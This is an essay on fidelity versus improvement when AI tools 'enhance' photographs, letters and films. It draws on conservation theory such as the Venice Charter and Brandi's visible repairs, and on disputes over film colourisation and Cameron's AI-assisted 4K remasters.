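# Fidelity and improvement when AI tools enhance creative works

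## What can "enhance this" mean?

AI enhancement tools take an existing photograph, film, recording or piece of writing and return an altered version. Some do a single job, such as removing scratches or raising the resolution of a video. Others are chatbots and photo apps that accept requests in ordinary words. Users may want fidelity, which means keeping to the work as it is, as it first was, or as its maker meant it. They may also want improvement, which means making the work better by some standard, whether or not it ever met that standard. "Enhance", "restore" and "improve" can each express either wish, so the outcome often depends on the tool's default, which is what it does when the user has not said what they want.

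Software companies encourage short requests. When Google added editing by plain-language request to its Photos app, it gave "restore this old photo" as an example and suggested "make it better" for anyone who didn't know where to start. Google (2025) repeated "make it better" when it extended the feature to more Android phones. Even people who count such requests may not separate restoring an image from improving it. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analysed 2.1 million conversations with Google's image models and noted the features of each request. Their "Restore or Repair" feature covers bringing old, damaged or blurry images to "their original or improved quality", although restoring a torn photograph and improving it can produce very different pictures.

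### One portrait, four results

Suppose a user uploads a scan of a black-and-white family portrait from about 1930 and writes "enhance this". The print has faded, and the corner that showed the father's left hand has torn off. The youngest daughter's face is blurred because she moved while the shutter was open.

A cautious tool removes the dust from the scan and stretches the contrast so that the greys run from near-black to near-white again. Almost everything in this version comes from the scan, but the software has to fill the spots where dust sat, usually by copying neighbouring pixels. The new contrast is also a choice, because no one can tell from the scan how dark the father's suit once looked.

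Another tool fills in the tear, giving the father a left hand. The fingers are now in a particular position, and the hand either has a wedding ring or doesn't. The surviving sleeve limits where the hand can go, but it doesn't show whether he wore a ring.

A third possibility is a sharpened, colourised picture. It adds eyelashes and the weave of the cloth, colours the dress blue and gives the daughter a clear face. A black-and-white print records only brightness, so a blue dress and a green one can come out the same grey. The face matters more than the dress, because relatives who never met her may think she looked like that.

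The last tool restyles the portrait with softer light, smoother skin, a plain modern backdrop and perhaps smiles. This goes further than filling gaps, because some of the changes contradict the scan, in which the family is not smiling. *VHA* (2026), a proposed method for checking AI-enlarged pictures, similarly distinguishes content that the true image does not support from content that the enlargement has lost or altered. The method needs the true image for comparison, which the owner of a torn portrait does not have.

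A reasonable person could want any of the four. *REALEDIT* (Sushko, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 57,000 editing examples from two Reddit forums where people ask volunteers to alter their pictures. On the forum for old photographs, people use "restoration" to mean mending creases, colourising black-and-white prints and making faces clearer, without distinguishing between them.

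### The same problem in a letter

The user also has a letter from a Yorkshire grandmother, who spelled as she spoke. One line reads "Ah wor fair capped to see thee", meaning "I was very surprised to see you". A worn fold has erased a word further down. This time the user asks the AI tool to "improve this".

The tool could return an exact transcript, or it could guess the missing word. It could standardise the spelling to "I was fair capped to see thee", which keeps her words but loses her accent. Or it could write "I was so surprised and delighted to see you", which is easy to read but adds a delight she didn't mention.

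Editors of historical documents have rules for the cautious end of this range. Ad fontes' *Transcription Guidelines*, from the University of Zurich, ask transcribers to preserve the original's spelling as well as its factual content. They also acknowledge that any reproduction of a text is an approximation, and they permit changes to capital letters and abbreviations. *Understanding our Editorial Approach*, a digital edition's guide, explains that the editors first transcribe what is on the page. They then record a regularised spelling as an alternative, but only if it sounds the same when read aloud, so "wor" could not become "was".

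### Where the added material comes from

Upscaling shows the mechanism most clearly. It raises the resolution of an image or video by estimating detail that the source does not contain. Many different sharp pictures would shrink to the same small, blurry one, so the small picture cannot determine which of them is right. *Hallucination Score* (2025) describes two approaches to this problem. A model trained only to minimise pixel-by-pixel error in effect averages the possible pictures, which produces a blur. A generative model instead produces a single picture that fits both the source and what it has learned from its training pictures about how faces, cloth and lettering usually look. The result is sharp because it shows one possibility rather than an average, but that possibility may be wrong. Such models can turn a face into another person's or change the text on a sign.

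*Hallucination Score* treats any detail that could not plausibly be present in the low-resolution input as an error. That is a sensible minimum, but it would not ensure that the enhanced portrait still shows the daughter, because a sharp picture of another girl's face could blur to exactly the same smudge as the one in the scan.

Writing tools work similarly. A language model produces text one piece at a time, choosing each piece from those that its training has made probable in the context. It replaces the word lost in the fold with one that commonly fits there. Where the grandmother's phrasing is unusual, the probable wording may well differ from hers.

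### Narrower words for the work

Conservators protect and treat works of art, which includes restoring damaged ones. The American Institute for Conservation's *About Conservation* page defines restoration as treatment that returns an object to a "known or assumed state", often by adding non-original material. So professional restorers also add things, sometimes based on an assumption, but the principles of minimal intervention and reversibility limit how much they add and keep it removable.

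The conservation committee of the International Council of Museums, ICOM-CC, agreed on common terms in 2008. According to ICOM-CC's *Terminology for conservation*, the same word could mean different things in different places. Its definition of restoration, which CAMEO's *Restoration* entry reproduces, is stricter than everyday usage and covers only work on an item that "has lost part of its significance or function" through past alteration or deterioration. Mending the portrait's tear would qualify. Colourising would not, because the print never lost any colour, and neither would sharpening a face that was blurred from the start. Both would be improvements, regardless of how an app labels them.

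Remastering means making a new release copy of a film, recording or game from its source materials, for instance by scanning a film's negative again for a new disc. It can include restoration, upscaling or neither. Over-editing means changing more of a work than the request called for, such as smoothing everyone's skin in a family photo when the user asked only for a tear in the print to be repaired. *Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks*, an analysis of 83,000 Reddit requests, found that AI editors often make touch-ups nobody requested. Over-editing is much harder to establish when the request is "enhance this", because those words set no clear limit.

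### Faithful to what?

Even a request for fidelity is ambiguous, because a tool can be faithful to the surviving object, to the work's first state or to its maker's intention, and these can require opposite edits. Suppose the grandmother accidentally wrote "the the" in the letter, and an aunt later pencilled corrections over the spelling. Suppose also that the photographer wanted every face in the portrait sharp.

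| Fidelity to | Torn corner | Blurred face | Aunt's corrections | "The the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surviving object | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Its first state | Mend | Keep | Remove | Keep |
| The maker's intention | Mend | Sharpen | Remove | Correct |

The case for preserving the surviving object is that damage and later additions belong to a work's history. Lisa Giombini, in the proceedings of the European Society for Aesthetics (2017), contrasts two sculptors' responses to damaged Greek sculptures in 1816. Antonio Canova refused to recarve the marbles that Lord Elgin had brought to England. Bertel Thorvaldsen gave the figures from a temple at Aegina new heads, drapery and armour. When restorers removed Thorvaldsen's additions in the 1960s to return the figures to their original state, they destroyed part of the surviving work. A few critics objected because the additions had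 by then become nineteenth-century art in their own right.

The first state is also hard to establish. Dykstra (1996), in *The Artist's Intentions and the Intentional Fallacy in Fine Arts Conservation*, notes that Seurat's *La Grande Jatte* lost its original luminosity within five years, as its yellow, orange and green pigments decayed. Very few people have ever seen the painting in that state. Similarly, a tool can estimate how much a family portrait has faded, but once everyone who saw the fresh print has died, nobody can check the estimate from memory.

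An artist's purposes do not fade along with the paint, but they can be hard to use as a guide because "intent" has many meanings. Dykstra works through eleven that the philosopher Richard Kuhns had distinguished, among them the artist's motives in life, the plan in the artist's head and what emerged from working with the materials. In the case of the letter, we may not be able to tell from the page alone whether the grandmother was attempting standard English and falling short, or spelled "wor" on purpose because that was how the family talked. If she was attempting standard English, she might have welcomed corrections. If the spelling was deliberate, correcting it spoils the joke, or the affection.

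Users sometimes apply a standard outside all three. In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to edit their own photographs with a generative tool and then interviewed them. In one woman's photograph, some letters of a "Happy Birthday" balloon display had fallen down, so she asked the tool to make the balloons neat. It misspelled "Birthday" and altered other parts of the background, but she preferred the result because the balloons had been in order when she first opened the door. Her edit was faithful to the party as she remembered it, but it was an improvement to the photograph, which had never shown the balloons that way.

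### Whose wishes count

At least five parties may have wishes about an edit: the maker, the owner, the user who requests it, the audience, and the people depicted. For the portrait, these might be a long-dead photographer, a cousin who keeps the print, the user who has the scan, the relatives who will receive copies, and the family in the picture.

One user in the collection of Sushko and colleagues wanted to frame a photograph for their mother's birthday. It showed the two of them at the grandmother's wake. The user loved the picture, but whoever took it had "put filters all over it", and they asked for someone to make it look more natural. The photographer presumably intended the filtered look, so the request went against the maker's intention for the sake of the mother, who was both the audience and a subject of the picture. When the researchers had the language model GPT-4o reduce each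 post to its essential instruction, it reduced this one to "Restore image damage and enhance clarity". The post mentioned no damage, and extra clarity might well have made the picture look less natural.

Artists disagree about how much authority they should have over their work. Dykstra quotes Fred Sandback on how his work should look over time: "This is my game and I want it played my way." Adrian Piper denied having privileged access to the ultimate meaning of her own work.

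The people depicted usually have the least say in how a picture is edited, yet people and related subjects account for 53.5% of requests, according to the appendix to *Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks* (2026). Google (2026) advertises that its Photos app can open a friend's closed eyes or make the friend smile, using other pictures from the user's private face groups. This can happen without the friend's knowledge. Most participants in the study by Wu and colleagues thought that edits could change backgrounds but should not alter a person's identity, especially the face. Even so, 16 of their 133 edit requests concerned faces. Twelve volunteers are too few to show how common that view is, but there was a gap between what they approved of and what they asked for.

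Much of this difficulty disappears when people edit their own drafts. The maker, owner and user are then the same person, who can say what they meant and reject any change that misses it. A draft has no finished version to preserve, and the writer normally wants to improve it, though they may still want to keep their voice (the habits of wording, rhythm and stance that mark a text as theirs). The grandmother, by contrast, finished her letter and posted it, and she cannot object to a new version. Many files combine the user's own draft with someone else's finished work. If the user quotes her letter in a family history and asks a writing tool to improve the chapter, only the sentences around the quotation are a draft.

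## What do conservators mean by minimal and reversible intervention?

Conservators mostly treat finished works, like the grandmother's letter, and two of the profession's restraints suit such works. Minimal intervention means doing no more to a work than its treatment needs, and reversibility means that someone should later be able to remove the treatment without harming the work. Both ideas grew out of a nineteenth-century dispute over old buildings, in which one side thought restoration was impossible.

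### Viollet-le-Duc and Ruskin

The French architect Eugène Viollet-le-Duc restored Notre-Dame in Paris, which had lost its spire and many of its statues during the Revolution. He built a new spire and, according to Gaussuin (2024) in *Viollet-le-Duc, an inspired vision of restoration*, reinvented the statues. His theory allowed for this. In an 1875 English translation, *On Restoration* defines restoring a building as bringing it to a completeness that "could never have existed" at any one moment. Gaussuin translates the French as "may never have existed", which is milder because the finished building could then match a real past state. Under either version, a restorer could give a cathedral its early windows and its late towers even if the windows had gone before the towers went up.

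Viollet-le-Duc was more careful than his definition of restoration suggests. He noted that medieval masons replaced broken twelfth-century capitals with ones in the style of their own day, and that archaeologists later misdated some of the replacements. A restorer who faithfully copies everything he finds may therefore perpetuate a later insertion. But if he replaces later parts with what "must have" been there first, he may erase evidence of an old repair whose cause might have revealed something unusual about the building. Viollet-le-Duc advised against adopting either approach as a rule, which left much to the architect's judgement.

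The English critic John Ruskin had already rejected restoration in 1849, when he called it "a Lie from beginning to end" in *The Seven Lamps of Architecture* and compared a restored building to a cast of a corpse with the skeleton still inside it. A longer extract in Building on the Built's *On Restoration* includes his practical objections. At Pisa, Venice and Lisieux he had seen restorers begin by smashing the old work, usually to replace it with cheap imitations. He thought even good new carving would lack the softness that rain and sun had given the old stone.

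*John Ruskin's conservation movement* quotes a passage in which Ruskin describes restoration as total destruction "accompanied with false description" of the thing destroyed. Destruction and false description are separate complaints. A mason who recut a porch would destroy old work even if he labeled every new stone so that no one was deceived. He could also deceive visitors without destroying anything, by setting an invented statue in an empty niche. The distinction matters for digital files, where only the complaint about false description still has much force.

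### What the Venice Charter allows

Twentieth-century conservators shared Ruskin's respect for old material but continued to restore, within limits. The best-known limits are in the Venice Charter, which an international congress of architects and technicians approved in 1964 and the International Council on Monuments and Sites (ICOMOS) adopted in 1965. ICOMOS's *International Charters for Conservation and Restoration* (2004) reprints the charter.

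Under Article 9 of the Venice Charter, restoration "must stop at the point where conjecture begins". Article 12 requires replacements for missing parts to fit in with the whole but be distinguishable from the original, so that the repair does not falsify the evidence. Article 15 is stricter about excavated ruins, ruling out reconstruction and permitting only the reassembly of fallen original pieces, with as little new material as will hold them up. Article 16 requires a precise record of every stage of the work, kept in a public archive.

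Article 11 protects later additions. Restorers may remove one only in exceptional cases, when it has little interest and what lies beneath is valuable and well preserved, and the person in charge of the work may not decide this alone. Thorvaldsen's heads for the Aegina figures would have failed Articles 9 and 12. Restorers removed his additions between 1963 and 1965, the period in which the congress met in Venice. But the removal would have had to satisfy Article 11, and its critics thought the additions were valuable.

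The Venice Charter is less precise than its reputation suggests. The English text of Article 9 calls restoration "a highly specialized operation", while the French text requires it to remain exceptional, which limits how often it should be done. *Observations on Concepts in the Venice Charter* finds that the English preface also misrepresents the original concepts. Houbart and Dawans (2015), who studied the drafting papers, call the charter a conceptual "bricolage", something assembled from whatever was to hand, and recommend reading it critically. The charter is good evidence of what specialists could agree on in 1964, but its wording is too imprecise to serve as a legal definition.

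The charter doesn't mention reversibility. The idea matters more for paintings and other objects that many restorers work on, and the most influential theory of how to treat such objects came from Rome.

### Brandi and the visible repair

Cesare Brandi was the founding director of Italy's central restoration institute and published his *Theory of Restoration* in 1963. He started from how people see a damaged picture. Viewers see a patch of bare plaster in a fresco as a shape lying in front of the painted figures. The surviving parts still imply a whole, which Brandi called the work's "potential unity". Brandi allowed restorers to help viewers see that whole on two conditions, which Lee, Park and colleagues translate from the Italian in *A Study on the Concept of Restoration*. The treatment must not create an artistic or historical falsehood, and it must not erase the traces of the work's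 passage through time.

Three working principles follow from this. An addition should be invisible at the normal viewing distance but recognisable close up, without special instruments. The material that carries a picture's appearance is irreplaceable, but the restorer has more freedom to alter the structure behind it, such as a wooden support. Each treatment should make future treatments easier.

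Brandi's institute developed a technique for the first of these, called *tratteggio*. The restorer fills a gap with fine vertical lines of watercolour, choosing colours that blend at a distance so that the figure looks continuous from across the room. The lines are still obvious up close. After bombing in 1944 shattered Lorenzo da Viterbo's frescoes in a chapel at Viterbo, restorers reassembled the fragments and filled the gaps with tratteggio.

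A restorer using this technique still can't paint whatever would look right. According to Lee and colleagues, Brandi held that restoration must proceed from what survives. Research into similar works could guide it but could not prove what had been in the gap, and he called the free invention of lost parts "imaginary restoration". In the torn portrait from the previous section, a restorer could hatch in the edge of the father's sleeve if the cloth is visible on both sides of a crack. But nothing in the print shows how he held his missing hand, so a restorer following Brandi would probably leave it out and tone that corner down to make the damage less noticeable.

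This still leaves much to judgement. Giombini (2018) explains in *But Is This Really Authentic?* that Brandi thought a work makes both an aesthetic and a historical demand. When a later addition disfigures a picture, the aesthetic demand usually takes priority and the addition is removed. But sometimes the historical demand should take priority, and someone has to decide which does in each case.

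### The professional codes

Codes of ethics turn these ideas into duties. E.C.C.O. (2003), the European confederation of conservators' organisations, tells its members to consider preventive measures before they touch an object, and then to do only what is necessary. Their materials should be as easily and completely reversible as possible and should not interfere with later examination. Members may remove original or later material only if preservation requires it, or if the material substantially interferes with the work's historic and aesthetic value. They should keep what they remove where they can. They also have the right to refuse any request they believe goes against the code, even from the owner.

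The American Institute for Conservation's *Code of Ethics and Guidelines for Practice*, last revised in 1994, states that any fill for a missing part should be reversible and detectable by common examination methods. The fill should not falsely modify the known character of the work, especially by covering or removing original material. This test of visibility is looser than Brandi's, because an American conservator may match a repair so well that visitors never notice it, as long as a colleague can find it with, for instance, an ultraviolet lamp. The guidelines also state that sometimes the right choice is not to treat the work at all.

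The American Institute for Conservation's draft revision of its code, *Code of Ethics and Guidelines for Practice* (2025), departs further from Brandi. It does not require reversibility and calls only for changes to be identifiable "when possible". It describes conservation practice as subjective and would let decisions made with the people concerned override standard methods. The institute's *Rationale for Changes to the AIC Code of Ethics* presents this as a shift from the care of the object towards a "human-centered approach". The institute still publishes the 1994 text as its code, so the draft shows where its drafters' thinking is heading but is not yet binding.

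### Old, new or whole?

Rules about how to treat a work don't settle what people value in it. In his 1903 essay *The Modern Cult of Monuments*, the Austrian art historian Alois Riegl described a conflict between age value and newness value. Age value lies in visible wear, such as weathered stone or a cracked surface, which anyone can respond to without knowing who made the thing or when. Newness value lies in a fresh surface and a complete form. Riegl saw that no treatment could serve both. Someone who cares only for age value would let a ruin go on crumbling and regard even careful repairs as an intrusion, while someone who cares only for newness value would want every sign of wear removed. He thought far more people favored newness, because most people find a thing beautiful when it looks whole and unused.

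Riegl also distinguished historical value, which is a work's value as evidence of a particular moment. A historian wants decay to stop but doesn't want a restorer to reverse it by guesswork. Much of modern conservation follows this middle course. A family that wants the 1930 portrait to look old but also wants every face to be clear is drawn to two of Riegl's values at once.

In 1978 the philosopher Mark Sagoff drew a related distinction between integral and purist restoration. An integral restorer returns a work to its state at completion, making new parts if necessary. A purist only cleans the work and reattaches original pieces that have come off. In 1972, for example, a man with a hammer attacked Michelangelo's *Pietà* in St Peter's, breaking the Virgin's arm and damaging her nose and one eyelid. Both schools accepted reattaching the fragments, but the Vatican's restorers also modelled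 replacements for the chips that nobody could find, which was integral restoration.

Sagoff defends purism by arguing that people value an artwork as the thing a particular artist made, and not only for how it looks. On that view, even a perfect new eyelid adds nothing that visitors come to a Michelangelo to see. Giombini accepts neither purism nor integral restoration without qualification. She argues that integral restoration can falsify an object's history, as she thinks Thorvaldsen's did. She also objects that purism, though suited to archaeological remains, treats paintings and statues as documents when they are also things to look at. Her criticism of purism seems right for the *Pietà*, where leaving the face smashed would have turned a sculpture about grief into a record of an assault. It is less persuasive for a family photograph, whose value depends heavily on showing how the people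 in it really looked.

All of these positions assume that authenticity depends at least partly on original material. In 1994, 45 specialists met at Nara in Japan to question that assumption. Carpenters rebuild the main shrine at Ise, also in Japan, every twenty years on an adjoining plot, using new timber and traditional methods. By the standards applied to a European stone cathedral, the current building is a replica. Viollet-le-Duc had written that builders in Asia put up a new temple beside the decayed one, but he took this as a sign that they had no concept of restoration. ICOMOS's *The Nara Document on Authenticity* (1994) states that judgements of authenticity cannot rest on fixed criteria, because values and the credibility of sources differ between cultures and even within one. Evidence of authenticity may come from materials, but also from design, use, techniques, setting and "spirit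 and feeling".

Some claims of authenticity are still better supported than others. The document repeatedly refers to the credibility and truthfulness of the sources behind a judgement. At Ise, the age of the timber doesn't matter, but someone can still be wrong about how the carpenters cut a joint.

### Where does the dirt stop?

Sagoff's purist is allowed to clean, on the assumption that dirt and old varnish are not part of the work. A dispute at the National Gallery in London showed how uncertain that assumption could be. The gallery's restorers had cleaned many paintings during the Second World War, and in 1947 it exhibited them. Natural varnish turns yellow and brown as it ages, so the cleaned paintings looked startlingly bright beside the others. Some visitors were delighted, while others believed the restorers had stripped off part of the paintings themselves.

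Brandi joined the argument in 1949 with an article in the *Burlington Magazine*. He thought that some old masters had finished their pictures with glazes (thin transparent layers of colour) or with tinted varnishes that softened the whole image. A restorer who dissolved everything down to the hard, bright paint might remove these along with the dirt. Neil MacLaren and Anthony Werner, defending the gallery, replied in 1950 that there was little evidence for such varnishes.

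The art historian Ernst Gombrich reopened the matter in 1962 by citing the Roman writer Pliny, who reports that the Greek painter Apelles covered his finished works with a thin dark coating to subdue colours that were too bright. Renaissance painters knew Pliny's work, and Gombrich suggested that some might have imitated Apelles. Joyce Plesters, a scientist at the gallery, answered him the same year. A story about lost Greek paintings is weak evidence of what any particular Venetian did, but Gombrich showed that a painter could have wanted a darker picture than the one under the varnish.

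Both sides wanted to be faithful to the artist, but they disagreed about which layer the artist had applied last. Conservators can sometimes find out by examining a tiny sample. If there is dirt between the paint and the varnish, the varnish was added some time after the painting was finished. If there is no dirt, the painter may have applied the varnish, or a dealer may have done so soon afterwards. If a picture has already been cleaned, a lack of tinted varnish doesn't show that the painter never used it, because solvent would have removed it.

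Cleaning does not restore a painting's original appearance, because pigments age differently. Some greens turn brown and some reds fade, so once the varnish is off, a blue that has kept its strength can look harsh beside them, in a combination the painter never saw. Even a restorer who judges every layer correctly is left with unevenly aged paint. Cleaning is also the clearest exception to the principle of reversibility, because whatever the solvent removes cannot be put back.

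### Objections to the two principles

Full reversibility is rare even when conservators add something instead of removing it. A resin that soaks into crumbling stone to bind the grains can't be drawn out again without taking the stone apart. Soluble nylon, a coating conservators once used to hold powdery surfaces together, can become insoluble as it ages, so a treatment they thought was removable can turn out to be permanent. An absolute rule requiring reversibility would forbid many treatments that keep objects from being lost.

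Conservators have mostly responded by weakening the requirement that treatments be reversible. Appelbaum (1987), in *Criteria for Treatment*, argues that reversibility comes in degrees and that different parts of a treatment call for different standards. For treatments that cannot be undone, she proposes asking whether they leave room for another treatment later, which she calls "re-treatability". This is a sensible revision, close to Brandi's principle about future interventions, but it gives up the guarantee that an object can be returned to its untreated state. A consolidated stone, for example, may be re-treatable even though the consolidation is permanent.

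"Minimal" has no meaning until someone names a purpose. The least anyone can do to a torn photograph is nothing. The minimum may be a good envelope if the owner wants to store it safely, or may include joining the tear and toning down the white edges if she wants to hang it. The Spanish conservator and theorist Salvador Muñoz Viñas has made this criticism at length. A person who has decided on a dramatic result can always call the work minimal, because it was the least that would produce that result.

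The principle of minimal intervention doesn't determine the goal of a treatment, so conservators need to set the goal before starting. Under the guidelines of the American Institute for Conservation, they should write a plan that gives the treatment's objectives, the reasons for it, its risks and, where feasible, the alternatives. If the stated goal is to make a work safe to hang, another conservator can look at the result and judge whether retouching the faces was necessary to achieve it.

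In *Contemporary Theory of Conservation* (2005), Muñoz Viñas argues more broadly against the idea of a true state, since an object's present condition is the only one it really has. A faded print is as real as a fresh one, and nothing in the paper makes the print's condition in 1930 the true one. Restorers who return a work to an earlier condition are therefore choosing the condition that they or their clients prefer and calling it authentic. He concludes that experts should not make this choice alone, and that it should take account of the people to whom the object matters.

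Much of this is hard to deny. Brandi already left the balance between aesthetic and historical demands to judgement, and the American draft openly acknowledges the subjectivity. The National Gallery's critics and restorers could have agreed on every chemical fact and still preferred different pictures. But once people have chosen which state to aim for, they can still be wrong about what that state was. If a family decides that the portrait should look as it did in 1930, their preference can't determine whether the father wore a ring that day. This is why the Venice Charter's rule about conjecture survives Muñoz Viñas's criticism. Restorers can use it to recognise where their evidence runs out, whichever state they are aiming for.

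### Which principles carry over to digital files?

Editing a scan leaves the original print unchanged. Ruskin's complaint about destruction therefore mostly doesn't apply, but his complaint about false description still applies fully, because relatives may take the edited picture as a record of what the family looked like. Similarly, working on a scan makes it easy to satisfy the conservators' principles that protect the object, but harder to satisfy those that protect the viewer.

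**Reversibility** is easier to achieve with digital files than with paint, because the user can make an exact copy before treatment and return to it later. Conservators now get some of this advantage with physical paintings by using removable masks and projected light, which leave the original surface unaltered. But a digital change is reversible only if somebody keeps the original file. A cousin who receives only the enhanced portrait can't recover the scan from it, and film enthusiasts make a similar complaint when only the remastered version is on sale. Lee and colleagues suggest that digital projects should replace reversibility with lasting access to the information and room for several interpretations, so that no single version passes as the definitive restoration.

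**Respect for later layers** also becomes easier. The Munich museum that owns the Aegina figures could show them as ancient fragments or with Thorvaldsen's additions, but not both. With the grandmother's letter, the user can keep one version with the aunt's pencilled corrections and another without them. Someone still has to choose which version goes into the family history. Article 11 of the Venice Charter would not let the person carrying out the work make that choice alone, but when an AI tool returns only one finished picture, the user has no say in it.

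**Distinguishability** suffers most. A conservator can find new paint on a canvas even when the colours match, because it differs physically from the old paint, but pixels carry no such difference. If a tool gives the father a new hand with the right grain and lighting, the hand may look no different on screen from the sleeve that the camera recorded. Tratteggio also translates poorly. Viewers could zoom in to see the hatching, as they would walk up to a wall painting, but fine lines may disappear when someone shrinks the picture to send it, and few people want hatching on a photograph they mean to frame. Lee and colleagues recommend showing surviving and hypothetical parts differently on screen, or recording the difference in data attached to the file. Their example is a digital model of Manwoldae, a Korean royal palace that burned down about 650 years ago, leaving only its foundations.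 The platform separates the conservation of those remains from the reconstruction of the lost buildings. That works for an educational model, whose users expect labels. The problem is much smaller in writing, because an editor can put a guessed word in square brackets and readers will understand.

The principle of **stopping where conjecture begins** applies unchanged to enhancement tools, but few of them could meet it. Brandi would probably have accepted filling a speck of dust from the pixels around it, because that is a small inference from surviving material. Choosing a colour for the dress is conjecture, and so is the detail that a generative upscaler adds to a blurred face. A strict reading would therefore rule out much of what these tools are sold to do. Lee and colleagues offer a less drastic answer, which is to reserve "restoration" for work that recovers a unity still present in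 the remains and call the rest "digital reconstruction". Under their terms a colourised portrait would be legitimate, but the feature that produced it could not be called restoration.

**Documentation** should be easier for software than for a human restorer, since a program can log its own steps. Lee and colleagues ask that each component carry a record of where it came from, how strong the evidence for it is and how much interpretation went into it. They use this requirement in place of Brandi's principle about irreplaceable material, which hardly applies to a digital file. A log of steps would supply only part of this record. It could include "filled region at lower left", which describes what the software did, but "no evidence for the position of the fingers" requires someone, or something, to have assessed the evidence.

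Conservators practise **minimal intervention** partly because every treatment puts an irreplaceable object at risk. Working on a copy removes that risk, and E.C.C.O. itself tells members to consider a reproduction when the intended use of a work would damage it. A conservator might therefore have no objection to a bold version of the portrait if everyone knows it is a version. The principle still matters for a copy because each unnecessary change is one more thing that could mislead relatives. To apply it, though, someone has to say what the treatment is for, as the American guidelines require before work begins. "Enhance this" doesn't give a purpose, so if a tool starts at once, no one can check its changes against a stated purpose to see whether it did too much.

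## Who decides how a remastered work should look and sound?

A studio or record label usually has a purpose when it remasters a work, but people disagree about whether it was entitled to choose that purpose. They appeal to three rules: follow the maker, the first release, or the audience. In practice the copyright owner usually decides, though none of these rules mentions the owner.

### Colourisation and the right to object

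In the 1980s computers made it practical to colour black-and-white films for television. An operator picked colours for the objects in one frame, and the computer applied them to the rest of the shot while keeping the original light and shade. Ted Turner, whose company bought the MGM film library in 1986, expected colour to attract viewers who would not watch black and white. Many directors were appalled, but Turner answered that he owned the films.

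Colourisation seems easy to condemn under two of the rules, because the films had come out in black and white and their crews had lit them for it. But not every maker objected from the start. Frank Capra agreed to pay half the cost of colouring *It's a Wonderful Life* (1946) and approved a sample. The colouring company then concluded that the film was in the public domain and that it didn't need him, so it returned his money and refused him artistic control. After that, Capra joined the campaign against the process. He seems to have minded losing control of the film at least as much as the colour.

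Orson Welles's contract gave him control over *Citizen Kane*. Ted Turner's company tested colourising the film in 1989 but gave up after its lawyers read the agreement Welles had signed with the RKO studio fifty years earlier. Few directors had such a contract, so others turned to moral rights, which authors keep even when someone else owns the copyright. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, recognises a right of attribution, which lets authors claim a work as theirs, and a right of integrity, which lets them object to changes that would harm their honour or reputation. In France, moral rights never expire, and they pass to the author's heirs.

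John Huston denounced the colouring of *The Maltese Falcon* before he died in 1987. In 1988 a French television channel, La Cinq, planned to show a colourised copy of his 1950 crime film *The Asphalt Jungle*. His children sued in Paris together with Ben Maddow, who had written the script with him. They won but lost on appeal in 1989, because the appeal judges applied American law, which treated the studio as the film's author. In 1991 France's highest civil court overturned that decision. It held that in France the right of integrity belongs to the people who created a work, wherever the work first came out. A court at Versailles applied the ruling in 1994 and found for the heirs.

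That gave makers a veto, at least in France. A veto can stop a broadcast, but it doesn't determine how much grain a restorer should leave or what to do about a scratch. It also becomes weaker evidence of the maker's wishes over time, because heirs have to estimate them after the maker dies, though Huston had made his unusually plain.

The United States required labels instead. The National Film Preservation Act of 1988 created a national register of important films, with up to 25 additions a year. Anyone distributing a colourised or otherwise materially altered copy of a registered film had to label it as altered and state that the director and writer had taken no part. Owners could still colour their films, so in Ruskin's terms the law addressed false description but not the alteration itself. The country joined the Berne Convention in 1989 without giving film directors any new moral rights,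 and Congress dropped the labelling requirement in 1992.

### When the maker wants the changes

George Lucas was one of the directors who asked Congress to act. In March 1988 he told a Senate subcommittee that "our cultural history must not be allowed to be rewritten". He predicted that owners would one day replace actors with "fresher faces" and warned that altered negatives might take the place of lost originals.

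Nine years later Lucas released special editions of his three *Star Wars* films. He added digital creatures, restored a scene he had cut in 1977 and re-edited a gunfight so that the bounty hunter Greedo shoots first. For the 2004 DVD of *Return of the Jedi* he replaced Sebastian Shaw, who had played Anakin Skywalker's ghost, with the much younger Hayden Christensen. He told the Associated Press that year that, to him, the earlier version of *Star Wars* "doesn't really exist anymore".

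Lucas's changes to *Star Wars* only partly contradict what he said in 1988. His main complaint then was about owners who altered films without consulting the people who had made them, and he was both the owner and the maker of *Star Wars*. But he had also argued that American films are part of the public's heritage, and that argument applies no matter who makes the changes. Someone born in 1990 who wanted to see what audiences saw in 1977 lost as much to Lucas's changes as they would have lost to Turner's. *Star Wars* was among the first 25 films on the national register, but the labelling duty had lapsed by 1997, and a label saying that the director had taken no part would have been untrue anyway.

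It is also unclear who "the maker" of these films was. Richard Marquand, who directed *Return of the Jedi*, died in 1987 and had no say in the later changes to it. Lucas replaced some shots by the effects artists who won an Academy Award for the 1977 film with computer graphics. He had a decent claim to authority because he conceived the story and owned the company, though part of that claim rests on ownership rather than on making the films.

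Makers also change their minds, so deferring to them can mean favoring different versions at different times. For the 2002 release of *E.T.*, Steven Spielberg digitally replaced government agents' guns with walkie-talkies. He later called the change a mistake and went back to the 1982 version.

### Grain and skin in James Cameron's films

In March 2024, James Cameron's 4K discs of *Aliens* (1986), *The Abyss* (1989) and *True Lies* (1994) raised the same conflict over AI tools. Much of it concerned film grain, the fine speckle that comes from tiny crystals in the film stock. Film Stories' *James Cameron, 4K remasters, and the use of AI* explains that grain became more noticeable as home video resolution increased, and that not every customer liked it. Software can remove grain, but heavy-handed software also removes skin pores because it can't distinguish them from grain.

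Hunt's (2024) review describes how *True Lies* was remastered. Cameron's company, Lightstorm, started from recent 4K scans of the original camera negative. Park Road Post, owned by the director Peter Jackson, then ran the scans through its own deep-learning software, which greatly reduced the grain and enhanced fine detail. The team also regraded the picture for high dynamic range, which gives brighter highlights on newer televisions.

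PetaPixel's *Old Movies Are Being Enhanced With AI Tools* reports that Geoff Burdick, a senior vice president at Lightstorm, told *The New York Times* that the negative wasn't damaged. None of this work was therefore repair. Burdick gave the example of a take that had the best performance but was slightly out of focus. "So now there's an opportunity to just go in and improve it," he said.

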